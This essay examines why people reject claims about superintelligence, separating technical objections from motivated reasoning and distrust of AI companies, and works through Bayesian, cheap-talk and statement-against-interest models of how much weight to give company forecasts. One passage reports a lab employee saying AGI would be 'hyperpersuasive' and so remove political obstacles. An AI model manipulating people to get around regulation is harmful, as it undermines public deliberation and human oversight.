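# Why some people reject the possibility of superintelligence: motivated scepticism and distrust of technology companies

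## What is being doubted, and what makes doubt motivated

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. People at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta say that it is coming, and some of them add that it could kill everyone. Many other people do not believe it. Some have technical objections, some find the prospect frightening or insulting and would rather it were false, and some do not trust the companies. One person can easily have all of these reasons, so it takes care to identify both why someone doubts and what they doubt. In public debate, people use the word "superintelligence" to cover several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

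The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition sets a high bar for performance, so a machine that outdid every living mathematician but could not handle a negotiation would not qualify.

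Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and much less clearly defined bar than superintelligence. Roughly, it means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures AI against it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people.

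Whether AI has reached AGI can depend on how AGI is defined. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, concluded that today's large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, are already AGI, since no individual human is good at everything either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applied the well-educated-adult standard and reached the opposite conclusion, because that standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities and the models researchers had tested in 2025 were poor at some basic ones, notably storing long-term memories. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected to Chen's argument on the grounds that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Newer models would not settle this disagreement,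 because much of it is about what should count as AGI. None of it is about superintelligence, which people often confuse with AGI, as Chen told Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. Someone can deny that AGI has arrived without taking a view on whether machines will one day surpass us.

### Four claims

People who argue about superintelligence are usually arguing about one or more of these:

1. It is possible: a machine of the kind Bostrom described can exist.
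2. It is near: it will arrive within some short period, often about five years.
3. It is dangerous: if it arrived, people might lose control of it, or it might kill them.
4. Today's companies will build it, by carrying on roughly as they are, with larger language models that help to design their successors.

A comparison by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who doubts most of these claims, helps show that someone can reject one of them and still accept the others. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining why anyone will soon be able to clone one. The audience would laugh. Suppose that one biologist in the room believes that scientists can clone the animal, that they will do it within five years, that it will eat people, and that the firms now raising money for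 the project will succeed. She could stop believing only in the danger, if she came to expect modern bacteria to kill the animal within a week. She could change her mind only about the date, and expect the same firms to succeed in forty years. Or she could doubt only the firms, because she thinks a government laboratory with a different method will succeed first.

Possibility is the exception. If nobody can ever clone a Tyrannosaurus, then nobody will do it soon and no firm will manage it. The biologist can still say only that such an animal would be dangerous if it existed. Doubting that superintelligence is possible is therefore a far more sweeping position than doubting that it is near, and evidence that it is not near does not automatically support the view that it is impossible.

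Some people do hold these mixtures of views, and the following three would be hard to arrange on a single line from sceptic to believer. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote in September 2026 that nobody knows whether such machines are possible and that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make them, yet he expects the attempt to do real damage, mostly through hacking. One reader of his dinosaur essay, a safety researcher who is himself sceptical of language models, agreed that they are not the route and that superintelligence is not five years off, but rejected nearly everything else. He argued that superintelligence is possible because human brains exist and run on algorithms, that twenty years is ample time for somebody to find another method, and that talks about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions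 on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a post in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity may lose control of it.

### Doubts that do not depend on who is speaking

Some arguments against superintelligence would be exactly as good, or as bad, if no AI company had ever said a word about it.

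One objection is that intelligence doesn't come in amounts. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, "is what the tests test". When the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected expert definitions, they found some seventy. Brock argues that, whatever intelligence turns out to be, nobody has justified the assumption that there can be more and more of it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns that the word itself risks merging speed, recall, reasoning and sound judgement into one property that engineers can simply turn up. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) similarly objects that the term "AI" makes separate, purpose-built programs for folding proteins, playing chess and translating look like one flexible mind.

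Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reach a related view from computer science. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over ever more tasks will lose to one that concentrates it. In their view, humans are specialists too, but don't notice because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is extraordinarily good at chess for a human, but weak compared with a program that is not hard to write.

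This argument counts heavily against talk like Wang's of a system "1,000 times smarter" than people, since nobody can say what the unit is. It is weaker against Bostrom's definition, which compares machines with people field by field and so needs no common unit. Goldfeder and his co-authors, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want the field to aim at systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and they do not expect machines to stay below us. Older research on mental tests does offer a definition of general intelligence, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, but the AI debate has made little reference to it. Whether that definition applies to machines as well as people is a separate question.

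Other sceptics accept that machines might surpass us but deny that language models will. Newport argues that superintelligence is many technical innovations away and that making the models bigger will not be nearly enough. Goldfeder and colleagues would add "world models", internal simulations that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions and to plan. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, suspects that people mistake more plausible sentences for better reasoning. Arnold (2026), interviewing the philosopher Tim Crane in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, restates Crane's deeper objection that a mind needs a single point of view, and that it is hard to see how one model that answers hundreds of thousands of people at once could have one. Crane may be right about minds, but his objection does not count against superintelligence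 in Bostrom's sense, because Bostrom's definition sets consciousness aside.

The plainer versions of this argument have had a difficult year. In the dinosaur essay Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything much beyond simple demonstrations. By October 2026 a column that is itself sceptical, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), in the Korea Times, could take as its starting point Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes over 80 percent of the code its engineers merge, and OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. These are the companies' own statements. Still, a doubter who thinks that language models lack something essential now has to say what it is, and preferably name a task that they will go on failing for want of it. Even a successful answer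 would count only against the near date and today's companies, because another method might supply the missing part. (Another of Newport's readers thought this reply too easy. Mind-reading must also be physically possible, he noted, and nobody seems close to it.)

The remaining argument is about the world outside the computer. According to the Korea Times column, AI has done best at coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data are plentiful, feedback is quick, and answers are clearly right or wrong. Curing cancer lacks these advantages. The column's best evidence is the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the leading scientists worked, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost by the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Cole Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't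 Appear in a Few Months?*, argues that a superintelligence would still need new observations, because nobody can work out the universe by thought alone. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and slow clinical trials to set the pace of medicine whatever happens in the laboratory. When she told this to someone from an AI lab, he answered that AGI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", so politics would presumably stop being an obstacle.

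Slow experiments limit what a superintelligence could achieve in its first years more than they limit whether anyone can build one, unless AI research is itself one of the slow, expensive fields. Informed people disagree about whether it is. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI automates only short stretches of the research and that each further step will demand exponentially more computing power and money. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI research resembles mathematics and that AI will become good at it just as suddenly. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but it relied on data that outsiders cannot check.

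The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he concedes that their arguments show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale. This seems fair to Teslo and Naam but is less fair to Brock, because if intelligence does not come in amounts, it may make no sense to say that AI will have more of it than people do.

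### Wishes and reliability

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. People usually do it without noticing. Motivated scepticism is a form of it in which people demand more evidence for an unwelcome claim than for a welcome one. For example, an illustrator might read an article saying that image generators have stopped improving and pass it on to her friends. The next day she reads a study saying that they have improved again, and she looks for flaws in it. She may well find a real one, but her scepticism is still motivated because she didn't look for flaws in the article she liked.

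Distrust, unlike motivated doubt, need not involve the doubter's own hopes. A person who distrusts a speaker gives a claim less weight because of who makes it, which is called source discounting. Someone who discounts OpenAI's forecasts because OpenAI sells AI is estimating how readily the company would make such forecasts if they were untrue. He might hope that superintelligence will cure his daughter's illness and still discount the forecasts.

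A thought experiment separates distrust of the speaker from resistance to the message. If a retired professor with nothing to sell made the same claim, distrust of OpenAI should no longer be a reason for doubt, but the illustrator's resistance should be unchanged. If OpenAI made the claim and the illustrator had a secure pension, her resistance should soften while the distrust remained. In practice the two affect each other, because anyone who dislikes a message has a reason to think badly of the messenger, and what looks like distrust can be a wish that the message were false.

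Many writers express doubt without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Salvaggio found the evidence for AGI flimsy but described the people who worry about it as well-meaning. Newport has come to think that the labs sincerely believe in their futurism. By contrast, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* targets the speakers, complaining that journalists trusted the warnings of two Anthropic researchers on the assumption that insiders know best. The popular view that such warnings are marketing is also about the speakers.

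The charge that doubters are moved by their wishes is older than the AI industry. In the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thinking, Alan Turing (1950) listed the objections he expected and called one of them "Heads in the Sand". It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing wrote that few people put it so openly but that it affects most of us who think about the matter, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He guessed that it would be strongest among intellectuals, who most value the power of thinking. He did not try to refute the objection, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. He offered no evidence for his account of people's motives, and he was writing about machines that think, not machines that surpass us.

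Chen and his co-authors have revived the phrase for people who deny that AGI has arrived, and one of them, Mikhail Belkin, attributes this resistance to a threat to human exceptionalism. But any side can make this kind of diagnosis. Donovan accuses the promoters of superintelligence of motivated reasoning. Newport thinks that when ChatGPT appeared, people who had spent years imagining rogue AI could not resist believing that they might save humanity. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that vanity also causes the opposite mistake to the one Turing described, because people flatter themselves that human intelligence is general and so set the goal for machines too low.

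Any of these diagnoses could be correct, but none would establish whether superintelligence is coming, because having a motive for a belief does not show the belief is false. A patient who finds a lump and cannot bear the thought of cancer may persuade herself that it is harmless, and very often it is. Turing seems to have understood this, since he did not rest his case on the claim that his opponents had their heads in the sand. He also answered, on their merits, the objections from mathematics, from consciousness and from Lady Lovelace's remark that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. A motive does affect how much weight other people should give the belief. If the patient would have called the lump harmless whatever it felt like, her doctor learns nothing from her saying so and has to examine it.

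## When distrust of a speaker justifies disbelief: the theory

If the head of a company would announce AGI whatever his engineers had found, his announcement is no evidence that they have built it. Most speakers, though, are at least a little more likely to make a claim when it is true, so a listener should move a little towards believing it. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, gives a way to calculate how far. It implies that distrust is a good reason not to be persuaded by a speaker, but usually a bad reason to conclude that he is wrong.

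### One claim and four speakers

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A listener who gives a claim a 20% chance thinks there is one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, so her odds are 1 to 4. When she hears something that bears on the claim, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false:

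odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI will arrive within ten years, and he and his listener agree on what "AGI" means. The listener has to ask how likely he would be to say this if it were true and how likely if it were false, and her answers depend on what she thinks of him.

| How likely he is to say it | Likelihood ratio | Her odds afterwards | Her belief afterwards |
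|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as likely if it is true | 5 | 5 to 4 | about 56% |
| Slightly more likely if it is true | 1.2 | 1.2 to 4 | about 23% |
| Equally likely either way | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Half as likely if it is true | 0.5 | 0.5 to 4 | about 11% |

In the third row, the company head is as a cynic sees him. He says AGI is near because he sells AI, and he would say so whether or not it was true. The listener should ignore him and stay at 20%. If she drops to 2% because these people always say this, she is treating his announcement as evidence of about twelve to one against AGI, which it cannot be if he would have made it anyway.

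A listener who decides to ignore a speaker may still have to lower her belief a lot. Suppose she trusted the company head at first and went from 20% to 56% on his word. If she then learns that he would have said it whether or not it was true, she should go back to 20%. This only undoes an update she should not have made, though her friends may see it as a conversion to scepticism. Many people first heard of AGI through news reports of company announcements, and they may find it hard to say what they would have believed otherwise. Distrust can justify a large correction for them, but only back to that starting point. Anyone who goes lower needs a separate reason, such as the technical objections to language models or the slowness of experiments.

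The other way to go lower is to find a speaker of the kind in the last row. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) gives the simple case of a liar, whose statements make the opposite more likely. A company head could resemble the liar if a company close to AGI might keep quiet to avoid alarming its rivals and regulators, while a company that was stuck might promise AGI to keep its investors. If the listener thinks that a company close to AGI would make the announcement with a probability of 40% and a stuck company with a probability of 80%, the ratio is 0.5 and her belief should fall to about 11%. But she needs some evidence that companies behave like this. The company head's profit from saying that AGI is near is not enough, because if he profits equally whether or not it is true, he is likelier to say it in both cases. That pushes the ratio towards 1 but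 not below it.

### From an opinion of the speaker to a number

Listeners rarely think in likelihood ratios, but they do have opinions about how reliable a speaker is. Hahn and colleagues show how to derive likelihood ratios from these opinions, using a model close to one by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable speaker reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. The listener does not know which kind she is hearing, so she averages over the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is.

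The coin should probably be weighted when the speaker is a company head. Suppose that unreliable company heads always announce that AGI will arrive within ten years. If it will, reliable and unreliable heads all announce it, and if it will not, only the unreliable ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that this company head is unreliable. A listener who is 80% sure that he is reliable arrives at a ratio of 5, and one who gives him a one in six chance of being reliable arrives at 1.2. A listener who gives him no chance arrives at 1, which is the lowest possible ratio because the worst speaker in this model is uninformative.

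The model also limits how far a partly trusted speaker can raise a listener's belief. Hahn and colleagues consider a listener who starts at 50%, is 60% sure that her source is reliable, and receives stronger and stronger evidence from it. Her belief rises but levels off well short of certainty, because better evidence from the same source does not remove her doubt about the source. In the AGI example, a listener who starts at 20% and is 60% sure that the company head is reliable can reach only about 38%, however astonishing the laboratory results he describes, if an unreliable company head would describe them too.

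A listener doesn't always have to take a speaker's word. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, distinguish a source whose endorsement is itself the evidence from a source who passes on evidence from elsewhere, as when a doctor relies on a laboratory's report of a blood test. With some arguments, the listener can check every step and fact, so it hardly matters who is speaking. If a company publishes a mathematical proof, for example, mathematicians can go through it line by line, and distrust of the company hardly counts against it. Distrust counts partly against Anthropic's report of how much of its merged code Claude writes, because outsiders depend on the company for the number but can argue about what it means. It counts fully when a company head says that he expects AGI within ten years and gives no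 reasons, because his judgement is the only evidence.

A rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for speakers who are worse than uninformative. The listener considers a range of possible speakers, from the perfectly reliable through the random to what Collins and colleagues call the "anti-reliable", whose statements are evidence for their opposites. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another. In their experiments, people did seem to treat some sources this way, though Collins and colleagues leave open whether people should. Doing so too readily can divide a community. When Olsson and a colleague simulated communities of people who followed the model, the communities typically split into camps that drifted further apart, because each camp took the other's testimony as evidence for its own view.

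### When talk is cheap

In both models, the speaker's reliability is a fixed trait. Economists ask what the speaker would choose to say, given what he wants and how he expects the listener to interpret it. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. A forecast of AGI within ten years comes close to fitting this definition, since nobody can check it for years.

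Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, founded the theory with a model of an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model, a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still tell her something, but only vaguely. In effect, he divides the possibilities into a few ranges and reports which range the truth is in.

Suppose the nearness of AGI has a score from 0 to 100, which the company head knows and the listener does not, and every score seems equally likely to her. She wants an accurate estimate, and he wants her estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact reports can't work, because if she believed them he would add 10, so she would learn to subtract 10, and he would then add 20. He can still inform her with a cruder report, saying "far" if the score is below 30 and "near" if it is above. She takes "far" to mean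 15, the middle of its range, and "near" to mean 65. If the true score is 20, he would like her to believe 30. "Far" leaves her estimate 15 points below that and "near" would put it 35 points above, so he prefers to tell the truth. The cutoff is 30 because at that score he would like her to believe 40, and both words miss by 25 points.

So a listener can learn something from a man she knows is exaggerating. How much she learns depends on how far his interests differ from hers. If he wanted her estimate to be at least 25 points too high, there would be no workable dividing line between his words, and she should disregard him. She should also disregard a speaker who wants her to think AGI is as near as possible, whatever the truth, because he will always use whichever word has that effect. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, explains that a speaker who shares the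 listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed to hers cannot credibly tell her anything.

An outright opponent produces babble rather than reliable falsehoods because listeners could learn from reliable falsehoods by believing the opposite, and he would then adapt. If customers always bought the car that the dealer ran down, he would start running down the car he wanted to sell. Believing the opposite of what a speaker says therefore works only while he doesn't know that listeners are doing it, or while he is really addressing somebody else. The second condition is more plausible for AI companies, because their heads speak to investors, regulators, recruits and the public at once and cannot tailor a single announcement to the most suspicious people in the audience. Even so, a sceptic who treats company statements as evidence for their opposites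 is relying on a pattern that the companies could easily change.

Few statements have no consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to communication in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. When speakers cannot lie, their silence is informative. If every laboratory had a result that outsiders could verify, the one with the best result would publish it. The second-best would then publish so that nobody mistook its result for a worse one, and so on until only the laboratory with the worst result had no reason to publish. A score on a public test that anyone can rerun is near this end of the range, while the forecast of AGI within ten years is near the cheap-talk end, though a company head who is repeatedly wrong may lose credibility.

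### Statements against interest

In the cheap-talk example, the listener's estimate rose from 50 to 65 if the company head said "near" and fell to 15 if he said "far". He was reluctant to say "far", so it was stronger evidence when he did. This is why a statement against interest, a claim that puts its speaker at a disadvantage, deserves extra credit.

The odds give the same result. Suppose the company head would announce that AGI will arrive within ten years with a probability of 96% if that is true and 80% if it is false, and would otherwise say publicly that it will take longer. His announcement has a ratio of 1.2 and raises the listener's probability from 20% to about 23%, as in the table. He would say that AGI will take longer with a probability of only 4% if it were that close, and 20% if it were not. That statement has a ratio of one fifth and lowers her probability from 20% to about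 5%. Her opinion of him is the same in both cases, but his statement is much more informative when it disappoints his investors.

Sceptics can also make statements against interest. If an academic who has staked his career on the view that language models are a dead end says that the latest one has changed his mind, his statement deserves more weight than another company announcement. If he repeats that they are a dead end, it deserves about as much weight as a company head's usual forecast.

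The cost matters only in comparison with what the speaker would gain by being believed. Economists have studied one extreme case, in which a speaker backs up his words by throwing money away. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who added this option to Sobel and Crawford's model. Burning money can make talk more informative even though it costs every speaker the same, whatever he knows. Speakers with different information have different amounts to gain from being believed, so only some of them will think it worth the price.

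An engineer who gives up valuable shares to warn that AGI is near has shown that he probably believes it, but not that he is right. A whole company of sincere people can be wrong. Newport, for instance, thinks the labs are sincere but mistaken. For a listener who agrees with him, the engineer's sacrifice removes doubt about his honesty but leaves doubt about his judgement as strong as before.

The listener also has to know what the speaker's interest is. A speaker's warning that his own product could kill people seems to go against his interest, unless it also persuades investors that the product is powerful. Whether AI executives acted against their interests when they called for regulation in September 2026 likewise depends on which theory of their business is right, and we can't settle that with the theory of communication.

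### Ten speakers with one interest

Suppose that ten company heads announce AGI within ten years, and that a listener who barely trusts them gives each announcement a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If each head's reliability were independent of the others', she could multiply the ten ratios to get about 6.2, which would raise her probability for the claim from 20% to 61%.

But all ten of them sell AI. If whatever makes one of them unreliable makes all of them unreliable, she could have predicted the other nine announcements as soon as she heard the first. The ten together then have a ratio of 1.2, and she should stop at 23%. The same is true of one company head who makes the announcement ten times. Ten identical statements would be strong evidence if an unreliable speaker chose each one by tossing a fair coin, since he would almost certainly have contradicted himself by then. But a speaker with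 a steady motive would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the repetition adds no evidence.

The heads of real AI companies are only partly independent witnesses. They share an interest in making AI look important, but the head of a company that is behind may also want to deny that a rival is about to succeed, and each has different engineers and sees different results. The listener should give ten of them more weight than one, but much less than ten independent witnesses. The same applies to ten illustrators who tell her that image generators have stopped improving.

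Even without a shared interest, ten speakers may provide only as much evidence as one if they have all read the same report or studied under the same people. *Public reception of climate science* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2016) criticises research on why the public doubts climate scientists for paying little attention to whether the scientists' judgements are independent of one another. Listeners can reasonably ask this about any consensus. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch have examined how people revise their trust when sources share a background, and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of this process.

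If the companies' own statements count for little as evidence, it is natural to look for people who say the same thing but don't share the companies' interests. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a supplement to a book on why superintelligence would probably kill us all, agrees that cynicism about the executives is often deserved. But it says that researchers with no corporate incentives, including its own authors, were giving the same warnings years before the companies existed, and that academics, a late Pope and a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission have since expressed concern.

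This is the right kind of answer, but it supplies fewer independent witnesses than it might seem to. A pope and a regulator have no shares in AI companies, but they presumably learned about the technology from experts, so on technical questions they add little to what those experts have said. The authors also recall talking to Sam Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and to Dario Amodei before he joined it, and advising all three against what they went on to do. The authors therefore hardly share the companies' commercial interest, though they may share some of the companies' ideas. The early researchers are useful witnesses mainly because they spoke when nobody could have been selling a chatbot.

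### Why rejection does not reveal a motive

When the head of OpenAI announces that AGI will arrive within ten years, the illustrator and the father of the sick daughter both dismiss the claim. The illustrator does so because the news is unwelcome, the father because he distrusts the company. A survey that recorded only their answers would count both as sceptics without showing that their reasons differ.

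When two explanations predict the same observation, that observation can't be used to decide between them. Social scientists call this an identification problem. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised it in a 2019 review of research on climate opinion. Researchers had often treated many American conservatives' refusal to accept climate science as a textbook case of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath argued that the evidence is equally consistent with people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

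Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common experimental designs often fail to show whether people's wishes affect their judgements. In one, outcome switching, researchers describe the same study to everyone but tell some people that it reached a conclusion they like and others that it reached one they dislike. In the other, party cues, they keep the information the same but change who endorses it. The first design also changes how plausible the conclusion seems, and the second also changes how trustworthy its backers seem. Either change could affect the judgement of somebody with no wishes in the matter, so people may be harsher on the unwelcome conclusion or the opposing party for reasons other than their wishes.

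The father is an example of how this happens in the first design. He gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance, and he is about to read a study that he thinks has a 50% chance of being sound. He assumes that a sound study gets the right answer and that an unsound one is equally likely to get either answer. If the study concludes that AGI is more than ten years off, he should raise the chance that it is sound to about 62%. If a study with the same methods concludes that AGI is near, he should lower the chance to about 29%. He rates the study less than half as likely to be sound when it reaches the conclusion he hopes for, only because he finds that conclusion unlikely. Someone who saw only his ratings could easily mistake him for an illustrator.

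Collins and colleagues describe how trust and belief affect each other. We believe a claim less if we distrust the person who makes it, and we trust a person less if they make a claim we find implausible. A believer who gives AGI within ten years an 80% chance will instead trust the same study more when it concludes that AGI is near. If both then read a second paper by the same team, only the father will discount it. They can end up trusting very different people without either having believed something because they wanted it to be true.

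In the second design, researchers could attribute a forecast to OpenAI for half of their subjects and to a university for the other half. If people accept the forecast more readily from the university, the reason might be that they dislike OpenAI, or that they think a university has less reason to exaggerate. Changing the source changes the likelihood ratio in the worked example, and a careful listener should take that into account.

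### The case that motive is there anyway

All this shows that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning is ambiguous, as some who believe in it have said, but not that motivated reasoning is rare. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's group loyalties shape their beliefs about risk, dismisses as invalid the many studies that show only that people did not change their minds when given contrary information. It recommends studying new issues, on which people have no meaningful beliefs yet. If partisans still divide over the evidence, their earlier beliefs cannot be the reason. Superintelligence may be a good subject for such a test because it was not a partisan issue until recently, although people who have seen films about killer robots already have some expectations about it.

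Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, replies with an experiment in which an unbiased person could infer nothing about whether a source is truthful. Participants first give the median of their beliefs about some quantity, the value they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source then tells them that the true answer is above or below their median, and they judge whether the source is truthful. Since they consider both directions equally likely, a truthful source and a false one each had an even chance of saying "higher". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and trust in the source should not change.

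On immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws, Thaler found that people placed more trust in sources whose messages suited their politics. Prior belief cannot easily explain this, because each message placed the true answer above or below the person's own median estimate, and people should consider both equally likely. A sceptic could object that people are bad at stating their own medians. Someone who gives a median date of 2045 but would really bet on 2060 should find "later than that" more plausible than "sooner". But such errors could explain the whole result only if they lined up with people's politics on one topic after another.

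Another approach is to hide a study's result from some of the people judging it. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, that compared people who knew the findings of the politically relevant research they were judging with people who did not. The second group provides a baseline, so researchers can tell whether believers are too generous, sceptics too harsh, or both. An earlier paper, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), made the same comparison and concluded that blinding both exposes partisan bias and reduces it. Blinding alone does not answer Tappin's objection, because the father's rating of a study would also shift once he learned the result. Researchers also have to measure people's prior beliefs and compare people who have the same beliefs but different wishes.

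If motive does distort judgement, there is no obvious reason for it to affect only one side. Ditto, Clark and colleagues reviewed many experiments and found that American liberals and conservatives show similar levels of partisan bias. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, they defend that finding against two critics, who had objected, among other things, that the experiments were tilted towards finding the two sides equal. Where those experiments used outcome switching, Tappin's objection applies to both sides.

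Distrust and motivated reasoning may also go together. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how well people tell true news from false, found that people with more trust in institutions showed weaker motivated reasoning, and that harder topics produced more of it. The link between trust and motivated reasoning is a correlation, so either could cause the other, or something else could cause both. But if the pattern holds for AI, which is among the hardest topics in the news, the people with the best reasons to discount the companies' claims will often be those whose wishes most influence their beliefs. Surveys that find distrust will then tend to find motivated reasoning too, and vice versa.

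Even a perfect version of Thaler's experiment would miss some motivated reasoning, because it measures how people respond to a new message given what they already believed. If the illustrator initially chose 2045 because she plans to retire in 2044, but then treated every message fairly, the experiment would record no bias.

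## The argument that superintelligence is a sales pitch

Many people who distrust AI companies think the companies talk about superintelligence because it brings in money. Some think the same of warnings of human extinction. The full argument has four steps: forecasts of vast power attract investment, talk of danger implies power, talk of remote dangers draws attention away from present harms, and companies that define the danger get to shape the rules. Different writers have developed different steps, and someone can accept some steps and reject others.

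### From investment to regulation

Few people dispute that ambitious forecasts help to raise money. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy* describes investors who urge founders to make the most ambitious claims they can about their product, because modest ones may lose out in a competitive funding round. Founders who do this may stop caring whether their claims are true, even if they are not lying. For an AI company, the most ambitious claim is that it will build superintelligence. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan argues that this claim also excuses a company from ordinary financial tests, since investors will not expect quick profits from humanity's last invention. He thinks this is why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. He also finds it suspiciously convenient that AGI is always forecast to be five to twenty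 years away, which is near enough to justify investing now but too far off for anyone to hold the forecasters to account.

Even the definition of AGI can depend on a company's finances. According to Tech Policy Press' *The myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

The idea that warnings about a technology can help sell it began as a complaint about critics of technology. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that spreads exaggerated claims about a technology by repeating them. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, passes on an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, in which Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is developing technology that is amazingly good at making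 people buy things. Doctorow calls this technology a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public that Meta can control minds is repeating Zuckerberg's pitch, so her warning is criti-hype even if she is sincere and hostile to the company. LeCun (2023), who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Vinsel's essay excellent.

Other writers have since applied the idea to companies that warn about their own products. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con* (2025), treat the "boosters" who promise paradise and the "doomers" who predict extinction as fundamentally alike, because both assume the machines will be enormously powerful. QOSHE's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), a column from the New Republic, observes that companies like Anthropic regularly warn of the threats from AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. This is suggestive,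 but Anthropic also sells a model that writes computer code, and investors might have invested as much without the warnings. To show that the warnings raise money, someone would have to compare companies that warn with similar companies that do not.

The step about present harms is mainly that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from them. O'Sullivan's example is the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device times her movements, and who hardly features in a debate about whether a future machine will kill everyone. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues similarly in Prospect that rules written around a fantasy of the future will miss where power lies now. O'Sullivan's evidence is that governments have followed the debate. President Biden's executive order on AI put its strongest duties on the largest models and on future ones, and Britain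 set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. But the same order also dealt with civil rights, competition and labour, and O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. He shows that superintelligence got some of the attention, but not that warehouse workers would have got it otherwise.

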